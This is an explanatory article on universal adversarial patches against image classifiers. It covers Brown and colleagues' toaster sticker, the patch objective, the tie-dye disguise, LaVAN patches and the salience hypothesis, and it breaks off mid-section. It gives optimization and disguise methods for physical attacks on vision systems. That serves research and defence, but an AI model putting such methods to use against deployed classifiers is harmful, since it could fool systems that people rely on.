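# Features and Class Imagery in Universal Adversarial Patches

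## How a universal patch is optimized and what it could contain

A universal adversarial patch is a small image that makes an image classifier report one chosen class, the target class, when pasted into almost any photograph. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) showed how to make such patches, and its patch for the class "toaster" looks much like a toaster. Patches for other classes can look like texture, noise or an unrelated object. An optimization procedure repeatedly adjusts the patch's pixels to raise the classifier's score for the target class, so the finished patch is evidence about which visual cues the classifier uses. This evidence is indirect because the patch also depends on the procedure's objective and constraints.

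### From pixels to one label out of 1,000

Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the benchmark's photographs, which come from Flickr and other search engines and each have one ground-truth label from 1,000 object categories.

A trained network takes in the pixel values of an image and computes 1,000 raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits. Only the gaps between logits matter, because a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

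$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Because of the exponential, small differences between logits can produce large differences in probability. With two classes, a lead of 2 logits gives a probability of 88%, and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%.

Brown and colleagues believe, but did not test, that patches exploit the use of a single label per photograph. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as true, so they argue that the network has to learn to detect the most salient item, and that a patch is more salient than anything in the real world. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) provide support for the premise about labels in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They re-examined ImageNet's validation images and found that 33.3%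 have several valid labels and that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. But they also point out that the original label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the photograph and often does not match the dominant object, which casts doubt on the claim about salience. If the same is true of the training photographs, a network learns to detect whatever best predicts the query, which only partly overlaps with what catches a person's eye.

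### Gradient ascent on an image

Training a network means adjusting its weights while the photographs stay fixed. Making a patch turns this round: the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the basic step as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a(x_t)$ is the score to raise (say, the logit for "bell pepper"), and $\epsilon$ is a small step size. The gradient, the fraction on the right, holds one number for every colour value of every pixel: how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains networks, computes it. The optimizer starts from random noise, takes a step, recomputes the gradient, and goes on until the score is high enough.

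Run on a whole image, this is feature visualization: making an image that excites one unit or class score of a network as strongly as possible. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did it for ImageNet classes with the objective

$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

in which $I$ is the image and the second term is a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on large pixel values. They maximized the logit $S_c$ and left the probability $P_c$ alone, because an optimizer can also raise $P_c$ by pushing down the scores of other classes. When they tried $P_c$ anyway, the images were "not visually prominent". Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had the same experience, which they report in *Feature Visualization* (2017), though they add that softmax may just be harder to optimize through.

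Nguyen and colleagues note that raising one class's logit can also raise a similar class's logit, even past the target's. For example, an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to excite "impala" strongly as well. A patch has to make the target class score higher than every other class, so Brown and colleagues use the target's probability instead of its logit.

The result also depends heavily on the constraints. Without any, the "bell pepper" optimization in Nguyen and colleagues' survey produces high-frequency static that the network classifies as a bell pepper, though no person would. With penalties on noise, such images may show several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole pepper. The survey suggests that the network may have learned only local parts, such as shiny green skin, or that changing the image pixel by pixel may make it hard to build a coherent whole, regardless of what the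 network has learned. Either explanation could also apply to any patch that looks like mere texture.

One of the constraints in *Feature Visualization* is to randomly jitter, rotate or scale the image before each step, which suppresses the static. This matters especially for patches because patch makers do something very similar, for a different reason.

### The patch objective

What Brown and colleagues maximize is the expected log-probability of the target class:

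$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P_c(A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

- $p$ is a candidate patch, and $\hat p$ is the patch that the optimization settles on.
- $c$ is the target class.
- $x$ is a photograph drawn at random from a training set.
- $t$ is a transformation of the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, drawn at random from a range that the attacker chooses.
- $l$ is a location in the photograph, also drawn at random.
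- $A(p, x, l, t)$ is the photograph after someone has applied $t$ to the patch and pasted the result over the pixels at $l$.
- $P_c$ is the softmax probability that the classifier gives the target class for that image.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the random draws of $x$, $t$ and $l$.

Computing that average over every combination is infeasible, so the optimizer estimates it by sampling. The method is a variant of Expectation Over Transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues presented in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They used it to 3D-print a turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. At each step, the optimizer draws a new batch of photographs, pastes the current patch into each at a new random place, angle and size, and computes the log-probability of the target class for each. It then traces the gradient back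 through the pasting operation to the patch's pixels, averages over the batch, and adjusts the pixels slightly.

Athalye and colleagues observe that the wider the range of transformations, the larger the change to the image generally has to be. A patch must also cope with any background, which is a lot to ask. In return it gets complete freedom within its borders, since it overwrites pixels and need not resemble what was there. (Brown and colleagues can also force the patch to stay close to a chosen starting picture, as a disguise, by adding a constraint.)

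Recent papers still use this formulation. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) restates the objective with the same average over images, transformations and locations, and *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes the same basic set-up for vision transformers, which split an image into tiles and process them as a sequence. Researchers usually measure a patch's effectiveness by its attack success rate, the share of test images that the classifier assigns to the target class when the patch is present.

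### Universal perturbations

Some of the most careful experiments on universal patterns use universal perturbations rather than patches. A universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that an attacker adds to every pixel of any image to change the classifier's answer. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) requires the pattern to stay under a fixed magnitude and to change the answer on at least a chosen share of natural images. With each pixel value changed by at most 10 on a 0–255 scale, the patterns changed the answer on between 78% and 94% of validation images, depending on which of six ImageNet networks they were used against. Although the definition names no target class, the networks assigned most of the perturbed images to a few "dominant labels".

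Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, study the version with a target. In the notation of the patch objective, they look for

$$\arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log P_c(x+\delta)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Park and colleagues write this as minimizing cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the target. The objective is the same as for a patch, but without the random positions and transformations, and with a different rule about what the optimizer may change. An image-specific perturbation is a faint pattern computed for one photograph that usually fails on others. Finding one is the same problem without the averaging.

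| | Score | What the optimizer may set | Averaged over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature visualization | usually the logit | every pixel of an image built from scratch, often under a penalty | nothing, or small random shifts |
| Image-specific perturbation | target's log-probability | a faint change to every pixel of one photograph | nothing |
| Universal perturbation | target's log-probability | one faint change to every pixel of all photographs | photographs |
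| Universal patch | target's log-probability | any values at all, inside a small region | photographs, positions, transformations |

### Two patches on ten backgrounds

To see one consequence of the averaging, suppose there are only two classes, the target and "whatever else is in the photograph", and that the target starts 10 logits behind on each of ten backgrounds.

Patch A raises the target's logit by 12 on all ten backgrounds. The target now leads by 2 on each of them, so its probability is 0.88 and its log probability is about -0.13. The mean log probability is therefore also about -0.13.

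Patch B adds 20 logits on two backgrounds and nothing on the other eight, perhaps because it works only on a kitchen counter. On the first two, the target leads by 10 and its log-probability is almost 0. On the other eight, the target still trails by 10 and its log-probability is about -10. The mean log-probability is about -8.0. The best possible score is 0, so patch A scores far better on the objective.

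A would still score higher than B if both added the same total number of logits. A adds 120 and B only 40, but if B added 60 on each of its two backgrounds, its mean log-probability would still be -8.0, because a log-probability cannot go above zero and B's are already close to zero on those backgrounds. An objective that averaged raw logits would then score the two patches equally. In gradient ascent, likewise, nearly all of the gradient comes from the backgrounds on which the patch still fails. Where the target trails by 10 logits, a small gain in its logit improves the log-probability by almost the same amount, while where it leads by 10, the improvement is about 0.00005 of that.

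A patch could also make a 1,000-class classifier predict the target by lowering the scores of competing classes. But those classes vary with the scene, from cars and traffic lights on a street to dogs on a lawn, so a patch that relied on this would need to suppress a great many classes at once. Strong evidence for the target works against all of them, so adding it is probably easier, though the objective allows either method.

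So universality favours content that works regardless of the background, but that content need not resemble a recognizable object. Static would score just as well as a drawing of a toaster if the network classified it as a toaster on every background.

Some evidence suggests that recognizable content tends to appear anyway. Park and colleagues computed perturbations, not patches, for the class "bird", and varied the number of photographs a single pattern had to work on. Patterns made for one photograph look like nothing recognizable, and birdlike shapes became obvious only at about 64 photographs or more. This is a judgement by eye from published pictures, but the trend is clear.

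The same paper sketches why a universal pattern should keep working after a shift. If the pattern works on nearly every photograph, it should also work on a photograph that has moved a few pixels to the left. Shifting that photograph and the pattern together back to the right gives the original photograph with a shifted pattern. A network that is roughly indifferent to shifts gives the same answer for both images, so the shifted pattern works too. Patch training does not have to rely on this effect, because it places the patch at random positions from the start.

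### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Content can also be meaningful to a network without being recognizable to a person. The standard vocabulary for this comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A feature, for them, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, for example how furry the image is, scaled so that its average is zero. They take two classes, with the label $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. With $\mathbb{E}$ now the average over labelled images, this means that for some $\rho > 0$

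$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \geq \rho$$

It is robust if, for some $\gamma > 0$, the correlation survives the worst change that an attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to image $x$, and the infimum selects the most damaging one. A useful feature is non-robust if an allowed perturbation can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training rewards any predictive feature, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that no person would notice.

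Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images so that it resists the attack. For each training image, the procedure searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Ilyas and colleagues view this as explicitly preventing the classifier from learning to depend on non-robust features.

Which features count as non-robust depends on $\Delta$, and in most of this work $\Delta$ allows only faint changes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), for example, defines a "permissible perturbation" as one whose overall size stays below a threshold, which a patch far exceeds. Suppose one feature is "there is a dog's face somewhere" and another is "there is a faint grain across the whole photograph". A faint perturbation can wipe out the grain but hardly affects the face, so the grain is the non-robust feature.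 A patch over 5% of the photograph can hide the face completely but leaves 95% of the grain unchanged, so against a patch the face is the non-robust one.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that a small perturbation leaves the robust features tied to the original class, so a successful attack must work through non-robust ones. This argument doesn't carry over to patches, because a patch can contain a complete and clearly visible toaster. Whether a patch works through non-robust features has to be tested by experiment, since it isn't true by definition.

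Defences show the same gap. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) used patterned spectacle frames covering 6.5% of the pixels to attack face-recognition networks that had been adversarially trained against faint perturbations. Strong attacks brought the accuracy of even the best of these networks below 40%. With stickers on stop signs, the best accuracy was under 50%. The same kind of network was much more robust to the faint perturbations it had trained on, so the training had worked, but for a different $\Delta$. These attacks were not universal patches, though they also put unrestricted content in a small area. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove that some trade-off between robustness to different perturbation types is unavoidable in a simple statistical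 setting. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found experimentally that robustness to one type sometimes lowers robustness to another.

A pattern might also exploit no useful feature at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, use the term "adversarial bugs" for attacks that exploit a flaw specific to one set of weights. To identify bugs, they train several copies of a network from different random starts and check whether the attack also affects the copies. Bugs proved fragile on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary image-specific perturbations kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while perturbations built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time. Crawford and colleagues did not test patches. If patches behave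 the same way, training over random angles and sizes should remove many bugs, making it more likely that what remains in a patch is related to the class.

### Four tests of what a patch contains

The claim that a patch "contains" its target class can mean at least four things, and each has its own test.

1. People recognize the class in it. The test is to show the pattern to people who do not know the target and ask what they see. Success ties the picture to human vision and leaves open which part of it the network responds to.
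2. The recognizable part works alone. Here the experimenter cuts out the region that people recognize, applies it without the rest, and measures its attack success rate against that of other regions.
3. A new network can learn the class from it. This means training a fresh network on images whose only link to their labels is the added pattern, then testing it on ordinary photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues and Park and colleagues did with perturbations. Success shows that the pattern carries useful features, whether or not anyone can see them.
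4. It predicts which natural objects will fool the network. If a patch seems to be made of stripes, then a photograph of something striped, pasted into a scene, should also push the classifier towards the target class. A correct prediction shows that the cue works outside optimized images.

A pattern can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a new network might learn the class from static that no person could recognize, and a patch with a recognizable toaster in the middle might work because of the speckle around its edge.

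## The toaster patch of 2017

The best-known universal patch is a round sticker that makes ImageNet classifiers report a toaster. Tom Brown and four colleagues at Google published it in December 2017. In two comparisons that bear directly on what the sticker contains, they tested whether pasting in an ordinary picture of a toaster would work as well and whether the patch would still work when disguised.

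### One patch, five networks

Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They made patches for the class "toaster" in three ways:

- For the ensemble patch, they trained one patch on all five networks together and averaged its attack success rate over the same five.
- For the single-model patches, they trained and tested on one network.
- For the held-out-model patch, they trained on four networks and tested on the fifth, which the optimizer had never had access to.

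"Adversarial Patch" used a picture of a real toaster as the control. For each patch size, it measured how often the classifier's top prediction was "toaster" after the patch was pasted at random places into 400 randomly chosen test images. With 400 images, a success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the success-rate curves should be fairly reliable. But they cover only one target class, although the paper presents the method as working for any class.

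In the code that Brown and colleagues released, the optimizer starts from a plain grey disc. During training it places the disc on assorted photographs, varies its width from a tenth of the image's width to the full width, and tilts it by at most 22.5 degrees either way. The ensemble version takes 1,000 rounds, or about an hour. The method doesn't need any photographs of toasters, so whatever looks like a toaster in the patch came from the networks' weights. BBC News nevertheless reported, in *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech* (2018), that the team made its patterns by sampling hundreds of photographs of toasters.

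The paper gives its success rates as curves. *LaVAN* (2018), in which Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg made smaller patches, states the main values. When the attacker has access to the network, the patch has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. A disc of that area is a little over a third as wide as the image. This is large compared with other attacks. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing one pixel was enough to make a network misclassify most of a set of tiny images, though that attack computed a new change for each image and accepted any wrong answer.

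The released code includes the output of one small trial of the held-out-model patch. The patch was a disc half as wide as the image, covering about 20% of its area, and it succeeded on 14 of 16 images. The held-out network was VGG19, and the four training networks included VGG16, which has almost the same architecture with three fewer layers. This was therefore a fairly easy test of transfer to an unfamiliar network.

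### The banana and the sticker

For the physical test, Brown and colleagues printed the ensemble patch on a standard colour printer. VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the printed patch beside the banana, VGG16 classified the new photograph as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

VGG16 was one of the five networks the patch was trained on. Brown and colleagues also tested the sticker on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app. This was a harder test because the app's network was not used in training. The sticker worked to some extent, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggest this may be partly because they had not optimized the colours for printing.

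They also advise keeping the sticker within 20 degrees of upright. Scientific American, in *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine*, reported that it works in any orientation, which contradicts the paper. The limit on tilt may also have affected the patch's appearance, since an optimizer that had to handle every angle would be less likely to produce an image with a top and a bottom.

### What is visible in the patch

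The patch shows a shiny, rounded box in swirls of bright colour, with what look like slots in its top. The box has no clean outline or consistent perspective, and there is no bread, cord or kitchen counter. Scientific American aptly described it as a "psychedelic toaster".

Others see a weaker resemblance. Karmon and colleagues write that the patches resemble the target class "to some extent". According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the patch "does not look like a real object". Brown and colleagues wrote in the workshop version of their paper that the patch "sometimes resembles the target class", but they dropped the remark from the later text. These are all impressions of people who already knew the target class. Brown and colleagues didn't show the patch to anyone who hadn't been told what it was for.

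For three photographs carrying a patch trained on Xception, the code's output lists the network's five highest-scoring classes. "Toaster" comes first each time, and "parking meter" is always among the other four. "Mailbox", "padlock", "stove" and "combination lock" also appear. Most of these are metal boxes or things with dials, which would make sense if the patch contained generic parts of appliances. This is weak evidence, though, because the classes below "toaster" all have probabilities that round to zero, and some of them may come from the backgrounds.

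### A real toaster does much worse

A picture of a toaster did much worse than the optimized patches at the same size, which suggests that the patches did not work simply by showing the network a toaster. BBC News reported that the real toaster was much less likely to distract the software, even when it was larger.

The released code again prints the results of a small trial, this time with the toaster picture cut to a disc covering about 20% of the image. Inception v3 classified 1 of 16 images as "toaster". At the same size, the patch trained on Xception succeeded on 15 of 16. The two trials used different networks and very few images, so the exact gap means little, but the trained patch also outperformed the toaster picture in the paper's larger test.

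In 6 of the 16 images, "toaster" was among Inception v3's top five answers, but something else in the photograph scored higher. In one of them, the network gave "gazelle" 92% and "toaster" 6%.

A weakness of the control is that it is a single picture of one toaster, while the patch came from hundreds of rounds of selection for this task. A fairer control would be the best of several hundred toaster photographs, chosen by the same score. That might close some of the gap, though I would be surprised if it closed all of it, given how large the gap is. The experiment didn't test this.

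Even taken at face value, the result has two possible explanations. The patch might contain toaster features in exaggerated form, much as a supernormal stimulus exaggerates a natural one. Or it might contain a toaster plus other patterns that no person would connect with toasters, and these patterns might cause most of the patch's effect. Comparing the whole patch with a whole toaster can't distinguish between these explanations.

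### Tie-dye and peace signs

To make the patch less conspicuous to people, Brown and colleagues trained versions that had to resemble a tie-dye pattern, some with a peace sign as well. In the code, the tie-dye version comes from adding a penalty to the patch objective:

$$\min_p \; -\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P_c(A(p,x,l,t))\big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert p - q \rVert_2^2$$

Here $q$ is the tie-dye picture and $\alpha$ sets how much a departure from it costs. At the optimum, any pixel $i$ that has not hit the limits of the colour range satisfies

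$$p_i - q_i = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_c\big]$$

So each pixel differs from the tie-dye in proportion to how much changing it further would raise the networks' score for the target class.

The code has two methods for making the peace sign. One paints the sign in black over the patch, optionally with some of the patch showing through. The other cuts the patch into the shape of the sign, so the background shows through the gaps.

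The disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness but, according to Karmon and colleagues, have to cover about 35% of the image to match a plain patch that covers 10%. The computer scientist Adrian Colyer, reviewing the paper on a blog in 2018, thought the disguised patches looked nothing like a toaster.

If Colyer is right, a patch can work without a toaster that people can see. The patch may still need toaster content, because the penalty limits departures from the tie-dye without ruling them out. The small differences between $p$ and $q$ could contain a toaster too faint for a person to notice but strong enough to affect a network.

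The disguised patch's loss of power also does not show that the original patch worked because it visibly resembled a toaster. Any constraint leaves the optimizer fewer options, so a disguised patch should do worse regardless of what the original relied on. A sharper experiment would compare two equally severe constraints, only one of which suppresses toaster-like shapes.

### The salience hypothesis

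Brown and colleagues' explanation is that training with single labels teaches a network to find the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Brown told Scientific American by e-mail that making the patch very salient turned out to be the best strategy when only the pixels inside a small circle can be changed.

The paper predicts that a system that labels each object separately should classify the patch as a toaster and be otherwise unaffected. It does not measure salience or include a comparison with networks trained on several labels per image.

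In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN, an object detector that draws a labelled box around each object. As predicted, the detector still recognized all the other objects in the scene. Liu and colleagues point out that it classifies about 20,000 regions per image, far more than one patch can reach. They don't say whether the detector labelled the patch "toaster", and "toaster" isn't among the 20 classes used in their main experiments, so we don't know whether that half of the prediction holds.

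They also showed that a patch can disrupt detection of the rest of the scene if trained to. Their patch for the class "tv" was only 20 by 20 pixels, but it cut the detector's mean average precision (a standard accuracy score) from 75.10% to 0.98%.

So the toaster patch depends on competition for a single answer. Any classifier that must give one answer has this competition when it answers, however people labelled its training images. The claim that single labels *taught* the network to look for salience therefore needs evidence about the labels.

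### How often is there a choice to make?

If nearly every ImageNet photograph showed only one object, a network trained on them would get little practice in choosing between objects. Since 2017, researchers have made several counts of how many photographs show only one object, with quite different results.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, had people identify every distinct object in 10,000 validation images, choosing from a shortlist of labels made in earlier steps. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used several networks to propose labels and had people check only the images on which the networks and the original label did not all agree. The table compares their counts with the later count by Volkov and colleagues.

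| | Images that people checked | Share with several valid labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 of 50,000 | 29% of those checked, or about 15% of all |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 33.3% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what each study counts. Beyer and colleagues' 29% includes single objects for which ImageNet has two synonymous classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to their initial rule of labelling every visible object, however small, which they later narrowed to objects that stand out on first viewing. Their annotations include a car's wheel as well as the car, and the T-shirt of a person standing near a fountain as well as the fountain.

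By any of these counts, images with several objects are common enough for a network to learn something about choosing between objects, though most photographs don't require a choice. Whether the label goes to the most salient object matters more for the hypothesis. Tsipras and colleagues asked their annotators to name the main object in each image. In 650 of the 2,156 images with several objects, most annotators chose something other than the ImageNet label. In the other 70% or so, no majority disagreed with the label, so "pick the main object" is a decent rule for guessing the label, with many exceptions.

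The exceptions arise because each image's label came from the search query used to find it. ImageNet's creators then asked people only whether the image contained an object of that class, not which object was the main one, and told them to ignore clutter.

Networks have partly learned the exceptions too. On those 650 images, they still predicted the ImageNet label much more often than they would by picking one of the objects at random. In an example from Tsipras and colleagues, people tend to name the military uniform as the main object in photographs labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet), but networks predict "pickelhaube". This is probably because photographs labelled "pickelhaube" often contain uniforms, while those labelled "military uniform" seldom contain a pickelhaube.

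Beyer and colleagues found something similar when they calculated how often an ideal guesser, which knows every valid label and picks one at random, would match the ImageNet label. For "desktop computer", which usually appears with a monitor and a keyboard, the guesser would match 29.9% of the time. Two strong networks from 2020 matched 71.1% of the time, and VGG16, the network from the banana photograph, matched 60.0% of the time. VGG16 also beat the guesser on "convertible", but did worse on "muzzle", "cucumber" and "swing". So at least one of Brown and colleagues' networks had learned some of the patterns in ImageNet's labelling, though less thoroughly than later networks.

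So single labels do teach networks to favour one object over another, though not simply the most salient one.

### Is the patch more salient than real objects?

The evidence for the other step, that the patch itself is salient, depends on what "salient" means. If it means that the network's answer traces back mainly to the patch's pixels, other patches can work without being salient. In Karmon and colleagues' gradient test, much of the responsibility often lay outside their small patches. *IAP* (2025) describes patches built to be barely visible and tests them with Grad-CAM, a method that maps which regions of an image contribute most to a class score. In about 70% of cases, the region with the highest score did not overlap the patch. These results don't establish whether the toaster patch is salient in this sense.

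Salience could also mean the strength of the network's internal response. Here Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, found something close to what Brown and colleagues had proposed. Many networks, including ResNet-50, end with a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. The network averages them and computes each class's logit from the average:

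$$S_y = w_y \cdot \frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j} f_{i,j} + b_y$$

Here $f_{i,j}$ is the feature vector at position $(i,j)$ on an $h \times w$ grid, and $w_y$ and $b_y$ are the weights and bias for class $y$. A patch directly affects only a few positions, so it can outweigh the rest of the image in the average only if the feature vectors at those positions are very long.

Suppose the grid has 49 positions. A banana fills 45 of them, adding 1 unit to the "banana" total at each, and an ordinary toaster fills the other 4, adding 1 unit to the "toaster" total at each. The totals are then 45 for "banana" and 4 for "toaster". For the "toaster" total to be higher, the toaster would have to add more than 11.25 units at each of its positions. Real photographs are less lopsided because background fills much of the grid, but the example shows how a network could detect a real toaster and still classify the image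 as "banana".

Yu and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-50 with patches covering 5% of the image. In the last layer, the patch changed the feature vectors at its own position by an average of 3.39 times the length of a typical feature vector from the clean image. In an early layer the ratio was only 1.05, so the effect builds up through the network. Capping the length of the vectors made the networks considerably more accurate on patched images, which is good evidence that the long vectors are part of how such patches work.

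They did not examine which visual content produces the long vectors. It could be exaggerated toaster parts or a pattern that resembles no toaster. Their derivation also assumes the averaging step, which VGG16 lacks, so it does not directly explain the banana photograph.

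## Patches for other classes on Inception v3 and Tiny ImageNet

The toaster patch's resemblance to a toaster could be peculiar to that class, but two sets of patches for other classes suggest that such a resemblance is common, though far from guaranteed. Karmon and colleagues made patches for 14 classes on Inception v3 in *LaVAN*. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, attacked small networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels.

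### The LaVAN loss

The LaVAN patches are 42 by 42 pixels on images of 299 by 299, so each covers about 2% of the image. The optimizer varied a patch's position but not its angle or size. This is an easier task than Brown and colleagues set, which is probably part of why these patches can be so much smaller than the toaster patch.

Call the class that the network gives the clean photograph the source class. Instead of the target's log-probability, Karmon and colleagues maximize the gap between two logits:

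$$\arg\max_p \; \big[\,S_{\text{target}} - S_{\text{source}}\,\big]$$

Each step therefore pushes the target's score up and the source's score down. This differs less from the toaster patch's objective than it may seem. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the patch's pixels is

$$\nabla \log P_{\text{target}} = \nabla S_{\text{target}} - \sum_k P_k \, \nabla S_k$$

While the network gives the source class a probability $P_{\text{source}}$ close to 1, the sum is close to $\nabla S_{\text{source}}$, so both objectives move the pixels in nearly the same direction. The directions differ more once the target class has the highest logit, because the logit gap, unlike the log-probability, can keep growing on backgrounds where the patch already works.

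So the LaVAN loss does not by itself favour a patch that works everywhere, but the stopping rule partly compensates. Each round uses a random photograph from a set of 100 and a random position, and the optimization ends only when the target class has reached 90% probability in 30 rounds in a row. A patch that worked on just a few backgrounds would almost never meet that condition.

### Valid and unlimited pixel values

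A network receives pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. For half of their patches, Karmon and colleagues clipped every value to that range after each step. They left the values in the other half unrestricted, so those patches could contain values that no camera or printer could produce. They compare this to shining a very bright flashlight into someone's eye. They then placed each patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs.

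| Result in the bottom right corner | Valid values only | Unlimited values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target class comes first | 74.1% | 89% |
| Target class gets at least 90% probability | 28.3% | 43% |
| Source class no longer comes first | 78.9% | 100% |

With valid values, about 94% of the changed answers were the target class (74.1 out of 78.9). The patches seldom changed the answer to some other class, although lowering the source class alone would also have reduced the loss. This fits the idea that a universal patch works mainly by adding evidence for its target.

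The corner test may also understate how well the patches work. When Karmon and colleagues moved the unlimited patches across whole photographs in steps of two pixels, the target class reached 90% probability at 83% of the positions on average. In the corner test, it reached that level in 43% of photographs.

Karmon and colleagues saw fur, eyes, beaks and the global shape of the target in many of the patches, and describe some as miniature versions of the class. They found this most noticeable in the patches with valid values. One possible reason is that an optimizer restricted to valid values has to improve the pattern itself, whereas an unrestricted one can strengthen a crude pattern by making its numbers larger. The difference could also come from the display, because an unrestricted patch has to be rescaled to the visible range, and a few extreme pixels would make the rest look almost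 uniform. As with the toaster, the observers knew which class each patch was for.

### Noise that fails when it moves by one pixel

Before making these patches, Karmon and colleagues optimized unlimited noise of the same size for one photograph and one position at a time. The noise raised the target class to 90% probability in 79% of cases (the paper also gives this figure as 75 out of 100) and made it the top prediction in 91%.

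This noise was fragile. Shifting it by a single pixel returned the network to the original class with high confidence. It also failed on other photographs unless a border of the original was copied along with it, so it must have worked together with the pixels next to it.

The patches and the fixed noise had the same network, area and freedom of pixel values, but only the patches had to work in new positions and on new photographs. High success on one photograph is therefore weak evidence of what a pattern contains, since an optimizer can exploit an exact alignment of pixels that has no connection with the target class. Using random positions and photographs rules out such solutions.

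### Why was "baseball" easy and "volcano" hard?

Karmon and colleagues also published a table of how well each valid-value patch did on photographs from 40 source classes. The paper's text calls the entries success rates, but the caption calls them average target scores. The caption is probably right, because 100 test photographs spread over 40 classes leave two or three per class, too few to produce a success rate such as 0.97.

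Averaging each target's scores over the source classes (and leaving out iPod photographs for the iPod patch) gives the following:

| Animal targets | Mean score | Other targets | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tree frog | 0.81 | baseball | 0.93 |
| jaguar | 0.78 | muzzle | 0.79 |
| kite (the bird) | 0.75 | mitten | 0.57 |
| vulture | 0.67 | milk can | 0.49 |
| tiger cat | 0.65 | iPod | 0.29 |
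| cock | 0.57 | monitor | 0.16 |
| rock beauty (a fish) | 0.57 | volcano | 0.11 |

Karmon and colleagues tried a small share of ImageNet's classes, so they can only speculate that classes with local structure, such as "baseball", suit small patches better than classes with global structure, such as "volcano".

The full table moderately supports the guess. All seven animals score above 0.5, and most have distinctive skin, fur or feathers that a small square could show. The four lowest-scoring classes are a landscape and three smooth, rigid objects, which are hard to identify from a small piece of surface. This would also fit the evidence that ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture.

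But other explanations fit parts of the table about as well. The usual size of the object could matter, since a whole baseball fits into 42 pixels at a size it might well have in a real photograph, while a volcano usually fills the frame. The iPod counts against that explanation, because it is small too. "Monitor" may do badly because ImageNet also has a class called "screen", and a patch that raises both logits splits the probability between them. Chance could also matter, because each class has only one valid-value patch, and another run of the optimizer might have produced a better volcano.

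A fairer test would first rate each class for local structure, for example by measuring how well the network recognizes the class from small crops, and then make several patches per class.

The patches also work less well on some source classes than on others. Even the baseball patch averaged only 0.18 on photographs of academic gowns and 0.50 on hatchets, and almost every other patch scored close to zero on both. Each class has so few photographs that one or two that the network classifies very confidently could account for the difference.

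### Repairing the error with gradients

Brown and colleagues proposed that a patch works because it is far more salient to the network than real objects. To test this, Karmon and colleagues took a photograph with a patch in it and used gradient steps to change any of its pixels until the network predicted the original class again. They then added up the absolute changes at each pixel. In a variant, the steps moved the image away from the target class instead of towards the original one.

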